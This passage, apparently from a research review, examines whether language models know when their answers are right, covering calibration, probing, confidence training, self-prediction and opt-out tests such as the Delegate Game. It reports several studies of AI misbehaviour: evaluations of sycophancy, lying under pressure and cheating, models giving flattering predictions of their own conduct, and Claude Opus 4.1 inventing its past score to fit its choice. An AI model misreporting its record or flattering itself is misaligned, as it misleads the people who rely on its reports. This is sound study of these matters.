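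The results for ranking were mixed. Tian and colleagues measured it by keeping only a model's most confident answers, computing their accuracy, and averaging over every possible share kept. On TriviaQA, the four-guess prompt raised this average from 0.869 to 0.896 for ChatGPT but lowered it from 0.915 to 0.814 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.816 for Llama 2. These differences don't isolate ranking, because the average also depends on how many answers are right, which a new prompt can change. The main gain, however, was in the level of confidence. This suggests that the two formats have different response biases, but it is weaker evidence on whether stated confidence contains information that the samples lack.

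Later results have been unfavorable to both methods. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages had a far higher ECE than token probabilities in the six open models they tested after post-training, the opposite of Tian and colleagues' result. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) retested both P(True) and the prompt for several guesses on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using TriviaQA questions.

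| Source of confidence, without further training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 10 | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| P(True) | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |

The prompt that asks for several guesses still has about half the ECE of token probability, but token probability is much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. P(True) does barely better than asking for a number. However, the retest put P(True) at a disadvantage because it used a small chat model and no worked examples. Kadavath and colleagues had reported poor calibration without examples and expected their methods to work less well after RLHF.

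The first and last rows of the table offer the most useful comparison for the view that training hides self-knowledge. The samples contain a good deal of information about which answers are right, but the same model's stated confidence reflects almost none of it. However, a tester collected and compared those samples, so the table doesn't show that the model could have used the information itself. Nor does it show that an outsider couldn't have inferred the information from the questions.

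### A repair with one threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where a model's output hides nearly all the information it holds about the right answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a possible conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half were copies with one change that made them invalid. The model had to answer YES or NO, and it answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

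The model's raw scores still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin, the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO just before the model answers. The margin was positive for every problem but usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer would change to NO. The researchers therefore chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%.

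Moving the threshold doesn't change the margins or the order of the problems, so the repair doesn't improve the model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. In signal detection terms, it removes response bias and leaves d′, the measure of ability, at the 1.72 that Villuri and colleagues found. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, a neutral threshold should give an accuracy of about 80.5%, close to the 81.0% the repair achieved. They got the same accuracy by placing the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid but not which ones. Four worked examples in the prompt also moved the average margin to the threshold, largely kept the order of the problems and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

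The paper also reports a rise from 84.8% to 94.2% for a larger, 8-billion-parameter model and presents it as part of the same one-parameter repair, but this gain came from obtaining an answer where the model's free-form replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues had counted these replies, 113 of 1,200, as errors. When they forced the model to choose between the two words, it scored 94.3% with no adjustment to the threshold, so its bias was already close to neutral.

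Preference training didn't create the small model's bias either. The pretrained version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The pretrained 4-billion-parameter version was close to neutral. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from pretraining in small models and disappears with scale. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an output can hide information, but not that human ratings caused this.

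This result bears only indirectly on self-knowledge. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on which model is asked, so the margin measures skill at logic. The task resembles P(True), in which the model also judges a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is also a question about the world, even when the model proposed the answer itself. The result is still relevant to how self-knowledge is tested, because a model that calls all its answers correct may give "True" a higher probability when the answer is right, and a test based only on the model's text would miss this.

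Villuri and colleagues also ran a test closer to self-knowledge, in which models wrote their own conclusions and a classifier used their internal activations to predict which were right. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.818 on new structures under strict marking. A classifier given only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.947. Before the model had written anything, four features of the problem, including the number of premises, predicted success better than any classifier trained on the activations. These models often failed by writing fragments, which makes their errors unusually easy to detect from the text. Even so, a classifier that predicts a model's errors from its activations is evidence of self-knowledge only if it outperforms one based on the text alone.

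### Training models to report calibrated confidence

If the information is present but badly expressed, training on the right target should bring it out. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning. Llama 3 8B Instruct first answers a TriviaQA question, and then, in a separate step, states its confidence p̂ as a whole number from 0 to 10, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward is

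$$R=\begin{cases}\log \hat p & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \log(1-\hat p) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

with p̂ kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithm stays finite. This is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns −0.61 on average and stating 90% earns −0.76. The reward applies only to the confidence, so the training gives the model no reason to change its answers.

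On new TriviaQA questions, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A separate classifier trained on the model's activations had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). The trivia-trained model's AUROC improved less on other datasets. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665 and ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639 but ECE did not improve.

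Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used supervised training instead. They had each model solve about 750 GSM8K problems ten times, then trained it to write its success rate on each problem after its answer, such as "70" for seven correct attempts out of ten. The training loss included only the tokens of the confidence score. For Llama 3.2 3B, AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813 on GSM8K test problems and from 0.496 to 0.630 on the harder MATH-500 problems. ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.207 to 0.057. The smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B gained less, with AUROC reaching 0.677 on GSM8K and hardly changing on MATH-500.

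Jang and colleagues included a control with random confidence labels. Its ECE was about 0.11, only 0.05 higher than with the correct labels. Random labels therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement in ECE, although they carried no information about any problem. Lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence overall is enough to bring it closer to the model's accuracy. The paper gives no AUROC for this control, which would show how much the model learned about individual problems from the correct labels.

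*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a training target closer to self-knowledge. Its method, RLMF, mainly rewards a model when the confidence it states for each sentence matches how consistently its other samples support that sentence. If a claim appears in 60% of the samples, a stated confidence of 60% is faithful in this sense, even if the claim is false. Smaller parts of the reward cover accuracy, ordinary calibration and format.

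RLMF adds a judgement about the judgement. After each response, the model predicts the share F of sentences whose stated confidence will fall close enough to its consistency across samples. The training then computes

$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

and, for responses with above-average faithfulness, multiplies the part of the learning signal that concerns faithfulness by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.7, the factor is 1.96. If the actual share is 0.2, the factor is 1.51. Good responses thus count for more when the model also judged them accurately.

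Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 2,000 questions from PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, and evaluated them on ten data sets. On their scale, where 1 means stated confidence agrees perfectly with sample consistency, Llama rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the extra factor, the same reinforcement learning reached 0.77 for Llama and only 0.51 for Qwen. This second Qwen model improved from 0.53 to 0.75 on PopQA but dropped from 0.54 to 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of recognising false statements.

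### Revealed or created?

These results partly support the inference that models have self-knowledge. Under the logarithmic reward, a model that can't tell one question from another does best by stating its overall accuracy every time. On TriviaQA, it would always state 63% and have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.859 on new questions therefore requires information about individual questions. Much of that information seems to have been available before training, since agreement among the untrained model's samples already gave an AUROC of 0.821. Llama 3.2 can't have learned which test problems it would get wrong from 750 arithmetic problems with confidence labels.

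But information about individual questions is not necessarily information about the model. An outsider who saw thousands of trivia questions, each labelled by whether the model got it right, would also learn that it does badly on minor politicians and well on capital cities. The natural control is a predictor that reads only the questions and trains on the same labels, and none of the three studies includes one among its main results. RLMF has the same gap, even though its target is more specific to the model, because models tend to give inconsistent answers about obscure subjects, and anyone can recognise many of those subjects as obscure.

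Transfer to new data helps separate the two readings, though not as much as its advocates suggest. RLMF training on facts about people and places also improved faithfulness on mathematics, where a rule about obscure names is useless, but the model could still have learned a more general rule about what looks difficult. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiment, AUROC fell from 0.859 on trivia to about 0.65 on the two new data sets. We would expect a smaller drop if training had only connected an existing estimate to the text. A defender can answer that both new data sets are multiple choice, where a model gets some questions right by luck and no estimate can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

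Training may also create self-knowledge rather than reveal it. In the TriviaQA comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C, which use a reward model's score instead of whether the answer is correct, left AUROC at 0.53 and 0.54. AUROC improved only when the model learned from whether its answers were correct. The model may need that feedback to find the right internal signal, or the feedback may build a new predictor.

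Jang and colleagues' training changed more than the confidence scores. Llama's answers to GSM8K problems became about a quarter longer, and a fifth of them now contained checks such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41% to 57%. The trained model therefore solves problems differently from the original model, whose self-knowledge was in question. Its text may also contain new signs of error that it can use to judge its confidence. Jang and colleagues did find similar calibration curves when they asked for confidence before the reasoning, which suggests that the checks aren't the whole explanation. RLMF raises a related problem, because a model can match its stated confidence to its samples by changing either one. Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41% during that training, so its answers changed as well.

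The most direct test of the inference is still from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. In the TriviaQA test set, only A got 650 of the questions right, and only B got another 826 right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. If both models had relied on the same knowledge of what is hard, they would have agreed about which set was harder. Each gap would exceed two standard errors even if the scores were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1.

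The gaps are only about six points, however, and each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers. To find out whether that record was enough, Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model on the other's record. Models A and B predicted A's successes equally well after training on A's record, each with an AUROC of 0.863. After training on B's record, B predicted its own successes slightly better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Even the equal result doesn't prove that the record alone was enough, because B is also a language model and its training data overlaps with A's. B may have predicted A's successes partly by checking what it could recall itself.

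## The case that models know what is hard in general, not what is hard for them

Language models trained on similar text tend to fail on the same questions. Hedging that matches a model's errors may therefore reflect only knowledge of which questions are hard in general, so an experiment that rules out either preference training or self-knowledge as the explanation doesn't establish the other.

Language models do seem to encode what is hard in general. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers to predict difficulty from a model's activations before it began to answer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for human test-takers, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.88 for human difficulty on competition mathematics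 and 0.58 for school problems rated by how language models did on them. Ratings based on models' attempts are noisy, which may explain part of the gap.

### Predicting behaviour with and without the self

Blandfort and Pawar tested how specific a model's predictions about its own behaviour are to that model. They divided each of nine behavioural evaluations into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is one MMLU subject, and the measured rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Other evaluations cover demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points in an exam and breaking company policy in simulated airline service. Only one, Capability, measures accuracy, as the share of questions a model gets right in each MMLU subject.

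Each prediction method gives an expected rate for every condition. Its score is the correlation between expected and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations. The study's twelve entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with reasoning and once without. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts on one part of the data, wrote down their expectations, and then scored the frozen test split only once. They also estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the sampling error in the measured rates, and excluded cases that were too noisy to score.

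| Information available | Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates elsewhere in the evaluation | The model, about itself | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates elsewhere in the evaluation | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.28 | 0.19 |
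| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, with no questions asked | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Showing the model the exact questions helps a lot, but asking about the model itself rather than about difficulty in general does not. The paired difference between the self question and the general question was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the prompts on the development data so that the word "you" did not appear before the final question. With the exact questions shown, the two versions then scored 0.37 and 0.38.

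The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. It therefore doesn't show that any single other model predicted a model's behaviour better than that model did itself. A fairer comparison uses only each model's answers about itself. These correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

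The outside analyst might also have done better because it is more skilled at reading records. To remove this advantage, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read all six models' records and predict the remaining rates. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

However, a defender of self-knowledge can reasonably reply that equal scores on the self question and the general question could mean that a model uses information about itself to answer both. The same network answers the general question, and may work through each test question to do so. In a check on the development data, models predicted how a named other model would score on particular MMLU questions. Their predictions correlated 0.21 with that model's accuracy and 0.28 with their own, so some information about the predicting model enters its answers even when the question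 is about another system.

### A flattering shift

Naming the model does change the level of its predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 points when given only a description and by 9 points when given the exact questions. On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, models given only a description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they had fixed in advance.

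The wording also seems to change the kind of answer. When a model is asked what it would do, it often answers with a policy, such as "I would not", and gives exactly 0%. When the same model is asked about AI agents, it more often estimates a frequency. In 27% of paired answers to individual questions, only the answer about itself was zero, and in 3% only the answer about AI agents was.

Most of the overconfidence about accuracy remained when models were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. Models that saw the exact MMLU questions overstated their own accuracy by 7 points and that of AI agents in general by 5. This 2-point self-effect is much smaller than the 18-point effect Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they attributed a finished answer to the model. A model may favour an answer it appears to have given more than it favours its own abilities, though the two studies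 used different models and prompts.

### The share that is specific to a model

To estimate how far a model departs from the others, and so how much room there is for self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar take the correlation $r_{\text{pool}}$ between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and divide it by the noise ceiling $c$. The model-specific share of the reliable variance is then

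$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

The estimate is about 0.04 on Capability and 0.10 on the exam-cheating evaluation, but about 0.97 on airline policy. These estimates depend on which models are in the pool. They are upper limits because some of the remaining variance may reflect tendencies that no model could report.

A share of 0.04 means the ratio in the brackets is about 0.98. An outsider who knew only the average accuracy of other models could reach 98% of the highest correlation that noise allows. Perfect self-knowledge could add only the last 2%, far too little to detect with 23 subjects in the test split. On the development data, models' answers about Capability matched their own accuracy better than other models' accuracy by 0.17, but this advantage fell to 0.03 on the test split. Neither number is strong evidence about whether models know their own accuracy, because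 there was almost nothing specific to each model for them to know.

The null result on airline policy is stronger evidence, since models differ widely on that task. But that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and models were given just the start of each long conversation. They could have failed to predict their own behaviour because long conversations are hard to forecast.

The Capability column of the table also weakens the claim that models know what is hard in general. The average accuracy of other models correlates 0.83 with the model's own, yet models reached only 0.43 when they saw the questions and about 0.1 or less when they saw a description. They would have scored much higher if they knew well which subjects are hard for AI systems and could report it, so either their knowledge is incomplete or they express it poorly.

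### From subjects to single questions

Calibration concerns single answers, but Capability averages 20 questions in each subject. Suppose two models each get 15 of 20 anatomy questions right but miss a different five. Their subject scores are identical even though they differ on ten questions, and a model that knew which five it would miss would get no credit for it. The share of 0.04 therefore limits what can be learned about subjects, but the share for individual questions could be much larger.

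Capability also requires more than self-prediction, because a model must both anticipate its answer and judge whether that answer is true. Most of the other evaluations require only the first step, so Blandfort and Pawar don't treat Capability as a pure measure of behavioural self-knowledge. Their broad result is good evidence against trusting a model's account of its sycophancy or honesty, but only indirect evidence about its confidence in a date or a name.

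Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, which the researchers take as evidence that Llama has little self-knowledge. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done as well as either model. The comparison therefore can't show whether the two models had equally good information about individual questions or almost none.

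Their results for pooled records are more convincing. They trained one Qwen3-8B on the answers of eight models, each labelled right or wrong, and compared it with versions trained on a single model's record. The pooled version separated Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.857 for the version trained on Llama's record alone. Other models' records evidently help to predict Llama's errors. But the predictor was also given the answers, so some of its success may come from checking them against its own knowledge of the subject.

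In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-knowledge from knowledge of which questions are hard for models in general. They trained classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using activations from the question alone. One classifier used the target's activations, and others used those of different models. On the full test sets, the target's activations gave little or no consistent advantage. But on about 80% of factual questions the models were both right or both wrong, so a classifier using another model's activations could predict the target's success by predicting that other model's success.

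Ashuach and colleagues therefore examined only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA, the AUROC from the target's activations exceeded that from the best outsider's by 0.034 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.018 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.015 for Qwen2.5 7B. There was no such advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared only after the early layers and mostly grew with depth, which suggests that it comes from retrieving facts. Models differ in which facts they have stored, whereas the length of a calculation is the same for all of them.

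The advantage is real but very small. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gain as a percentage of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect 1, and those percentages imply that the target's own AUROC on these questions was only about 0.53 for Gemma, 0.50 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen. The selection also handicaps the outsider. Only one of the two models is right on each remaining question, so any information in the outsider's activations about its own success predicts the opposite of the target's result. The gap is still evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, but it overstates how much the target's activations add. A classifier found this information, so the models might not be able to express it as stated confidence.

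### Models trained to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers trained models to answer about 30,000 questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as "What would be the second character of your output?", without written reasoning. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the training data contained everything useful, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself.

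On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

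Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training on questions about itself. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A memorised record of the old behaviour would have produced the opposite pattern.

They suggest that a model succeeds by self-simulation, internally computing the response it would give and then reading off the second character. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the protagonist of a story they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. That result agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's.

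Later researchers disagree about whether self-simulation counts as introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires a model to report its own state better than another model given the same information could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter criterion from Song and colleagues, which requires self-report to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that takes the same amount of computation. Binder's task would probably not meet this criterion, because anyone with access to Llama can run the prompt and read the second character. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions, but doesn't infer that they are aware of their processing.

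Whatever we call it, a simulated answer could give a model self-knowledge in the sense used here if an outsider can't infer it from the question and it also indicates whether the model is right. Binder and colleagues propose that a model might turn the probability of its likely answer into a statement such as "I'm 80% confident", but their experiments don't test whether such confidence tracks correctness. In the related case of grammar, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements of sentences tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities, and it calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

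Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting single responses on held-out kinds of behaviour, but the average correlation for its estimates of how often it would behave in various ways rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved at the first task without a clear gain at the second.

They also trained models directly on records of their own behaviour to predict how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". In Gemma 4 31B, the correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.76 to 0.95 on new categories. But the training also changed the behaviour, by 0.05 on average for Gemma and 0.27 for Llama, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. The training didn't consistently improve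 results on the other evaluations.

Confidence in a factual answer concerns one response to one question, so it is closer to Binder's task than to a rate of sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network computes information about a single response while producing it, but never computes its average behaviour over many situations. If so, models could know something about their individual answers but almost nothing about their general tendencies. The small factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

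### A control that never consults the model

To rule out general difficulty knowledge, the outside predictor must not have access to the tested model's answer, probabilities or activations for the question. Asking the tested model about "AI agents in general" isn't enough, because its own attempt at the question can affect its reply. A tester can instead measure each question's difficulty by the share of other models that answer it correctly, then compare the tested model's confidence on right and wrong answers among equally hard questions. Suppose that, for each of 100 questions, half of the other models answer correctly. If the tested model is more confident on the ones it gets right, their difficulty for other models can't explain the difference.

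*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a model's strengths in particular subjects could be predicted from the question alone. Controlling for this requires a predictor that sees only the question, which the studies of confidence training lack. Tests that infer confidence from a model's decision to delegate need the same control, because the model may base that decision on surface cues in the question.

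Blandfort and Pawar made a simpler version of this correction by removing what other models' average behaviour could predict. After that, the models' self-predictions with the exact questions had a correlation of 0.12 with their behaviour (interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. Even this remaining correlation may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model may notice something about a question that any careful reader could see but the other models in the pool missed.

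## Testing by choices instead of stated confidence

A model's stated confidence depends on how the tester asks, the model's habits of tone, and the many human descriptions of doubt in its training text. In a choice test, the tester instead makes it worthwhile for the model to skip questions it would get wrong, then infers its confidence from which questions it skips. Psychologists developed these tests for animals, which can't describe their doubts. Critics found a weakness in the tests that matters even more for language models.

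### Opt-out tests on animals

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001), rhesus macaques saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews this work, reports that accuracy fell with longer delays and that the monkeys declined tests after long delays. But when they had the choice, they stayed accurate even on the long-delay tests they took. If they had only learned to decline after a long wait, they would have done no better on the long-delay tests they accepted than on those they could not decline. Something that varied between trials with the same delay must have guided the choice.

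The payoffs determine when declining makes sense. If skipping earns *s*, a right answer earns *R* and a wrong answer costs *L*, taking the test pays better on average when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$p>\frac{s+L}{R+L}$$

If an animal gets one grape for skipping a test, two for a right answer and none for a wrong one, it should take the test when its chance of being right is above 50%. An animal that skips every test where its chance is below 80% is too cautious, but it may still know very well which tests it would fail. Watson's evolutionary model of this test, in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (2024), therefore gives the animals two separate traits, bias and metacognition. These correspond to response bias and discrimination in language models.

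The main criticism of these experiments is that, after long training on one kind of test, an animal may simply learn to decline the difficult trials (Templer and Hampton, 2011, *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*). Suppose a monkey often confuses pictures of two similar birds. Choosing between the birds rarely earns food, while the skip button always earns a little. The monkey then learns to press the button whenever it sees birds, without consulting its memory of the picture.

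*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews several remedies that researchers have tried. Some tested whether the skipping carried over to new tasks and pictures. Others held back the rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that the animal couldn't link each outcome to a stimulus. To rule out *response competition*, in which an animal skips only because no answer attracts it strongly, a researcher can have the animal decide whether to skip before the test appears or place a bet after it has answered. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, a monkey picked the familiar picture out of nine, then bet on its answer by touching one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the other brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more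 often after right answers than after errors.

Subias and colleagues conclude that simple associative learning can't fully explain such results in great apes and some macaques. They add that people may also use external cues to judge their own memory, so an animal's use of a cue doesn't by itself rule out metacognition. That is a fair point about metacognition in general, but using external cues doesn't help to show self-knowledge, because an outsider can use them too.

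The corresponding objection for language models is that a model may skip a type of question because it was trained to. If it learned from ratings to hedge about drug doses, for example, it might skip such questions even in a game it has never played. Withholding feedback during the test doesn't help much, because the learning happened earlier. Outsiders also know little about how a commercial model was trained, whereas a researcher knows what a laboratory monkey has practised.

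### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Ackerman (2025) adapted the opt-out test for 17 models released in 2024 and 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, to vary the format and the kind of knowledge separately.

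The game begins with a baseline test, in which the model answers every question alone. To show the model how good its simulated teammate is, Ackerman then gives it a record of 50 other questions from the same set, with the model's own answers and whether the teammate got each question right. For each new question, the model either answers or passes to the teammate, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible.

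Since a right answer earns the team one point whoever gives it, the model should delegate when its chance of being right is below the teammate's. Suppose the model has an 80% chance on half of 100 questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and the teammate is right half the time. Either would get 50 right alone. If the model answers the questions where it has an 80% chance and delegates the rest, the team should get 65. But the model could do equally well by recognising which questions are hard for everyone.

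To test for this, Ackerman measured *partial correlation*, the correlation between two quantities that remains after removing what other measured quantities can predict. For a choice *x*, correctness *y* and one difficulty cue *z*, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If choice and correctness correlate at 0.30 and each correlates at 0.50 with the cue, controlling for the cue leaves a partial correlation of only about 0.07. Ackerman controlled for the question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters, and for human difficulty ratings or answer type. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

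After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right at baseline and delegate those they had got wrong. But the highest partial correlation across all models and question sets was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a rough guide to a model's confidence, because an unsure model sometimes guesses right and a sure one is sometimes wrong. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman therefore also used the *entropy* of the baseline answer, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the four options:

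$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln p_i$$

A model that gives one option 97% and each of the other three 1% has an entropy of about 0.17. An even split gives the maximum entropy, about 1.39. Most of these models delegated more often when their baseline entropy was high, and the strongest partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

This is better evidence that a model's choices use some internal signal of uncertainty, since Ackerman measured the entropy under a different prompt. It isn't direct evidence that the model knows when it is right. The baseline probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.75, so for some models the signal contained little information about errors. On the questions the models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers also differed from the ones they gave under the baseline prompt.

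The controls also don't account for what a model may know about questions that are easy for people but hard for language models. Ackerman had baseline results from several models on the same questions, so the other models' accuracy could have served as a stricter control.

### Difficulty cues and a bias towards answering

General cues strongly influenced the choices. After controlling for correctness or entropy, their combined correlation with delegation was often at least as high as the correlations that Ackerman interprets as introspection. Many of the cues were also misleading. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* baseline accuracy. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Models that delegated based only on their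 own chance of being right would not do this, but a habit of treating exact numbers as risky would produce this pattern, whether the models learned the habit from ratings or from ordinary text.

Still, when Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their replies mostly tracked difficulty cues more closely, and baseline entropy less closely, than their choices in the game did. Ackerman also tried a Pass Game without a teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and passing earned nothing. Choices to pass depended more than choices to delegate on how hard a question was estimated to be for college graduates. Perhaps having to compare itself with a particular teammate makes a model rely less on its usual idea of which questions are hard.

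Many models also had a strong response bias. Nearly all delegated more when the teammate was better, but some hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two question sets in two formats, and found a significant bias towards answering in 15 of the 16 combinations. GPT-5 had the strongest bias. Grok 3 was biased towards delegating, and once passed a question to a teammate that had got only 5 of 50 right, although Grok 3's baseline answer had a probability of 74%.

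Ackerman attributes the OpenAI pattern to a "personality" that RLHF gave the models. This fits the evidence that reward training raises confidence, but the experiment didn't compare any model before and after preference training. Models from one company also share pretraining data, instruction tuning and much else. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on these experiments, found broadly the same biases without a teammate, so a poor estimate of the teammate's ability doesn't explain them.

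Such a bias can keep the correlation between choice and correctness low even when a model has self-knowledge. If a model gets half the questions right at baseline and delegates only 5% of them, all of which it would have got wrong, the correlation is only 0.23. This limit may partly explain GPT-5's weak results.

The bias also lowers the team's accuracy. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that baseline, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

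A model's reports about itself make poor evidence because the model can make them up. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices, the model sometimes invented its score on the 50 earlier questions, apparently to suit the choice it was about to make. In one reply it claimed 11 correct answers and delegated, and in another it claimed 32 and answered.

### The Second Chance Game

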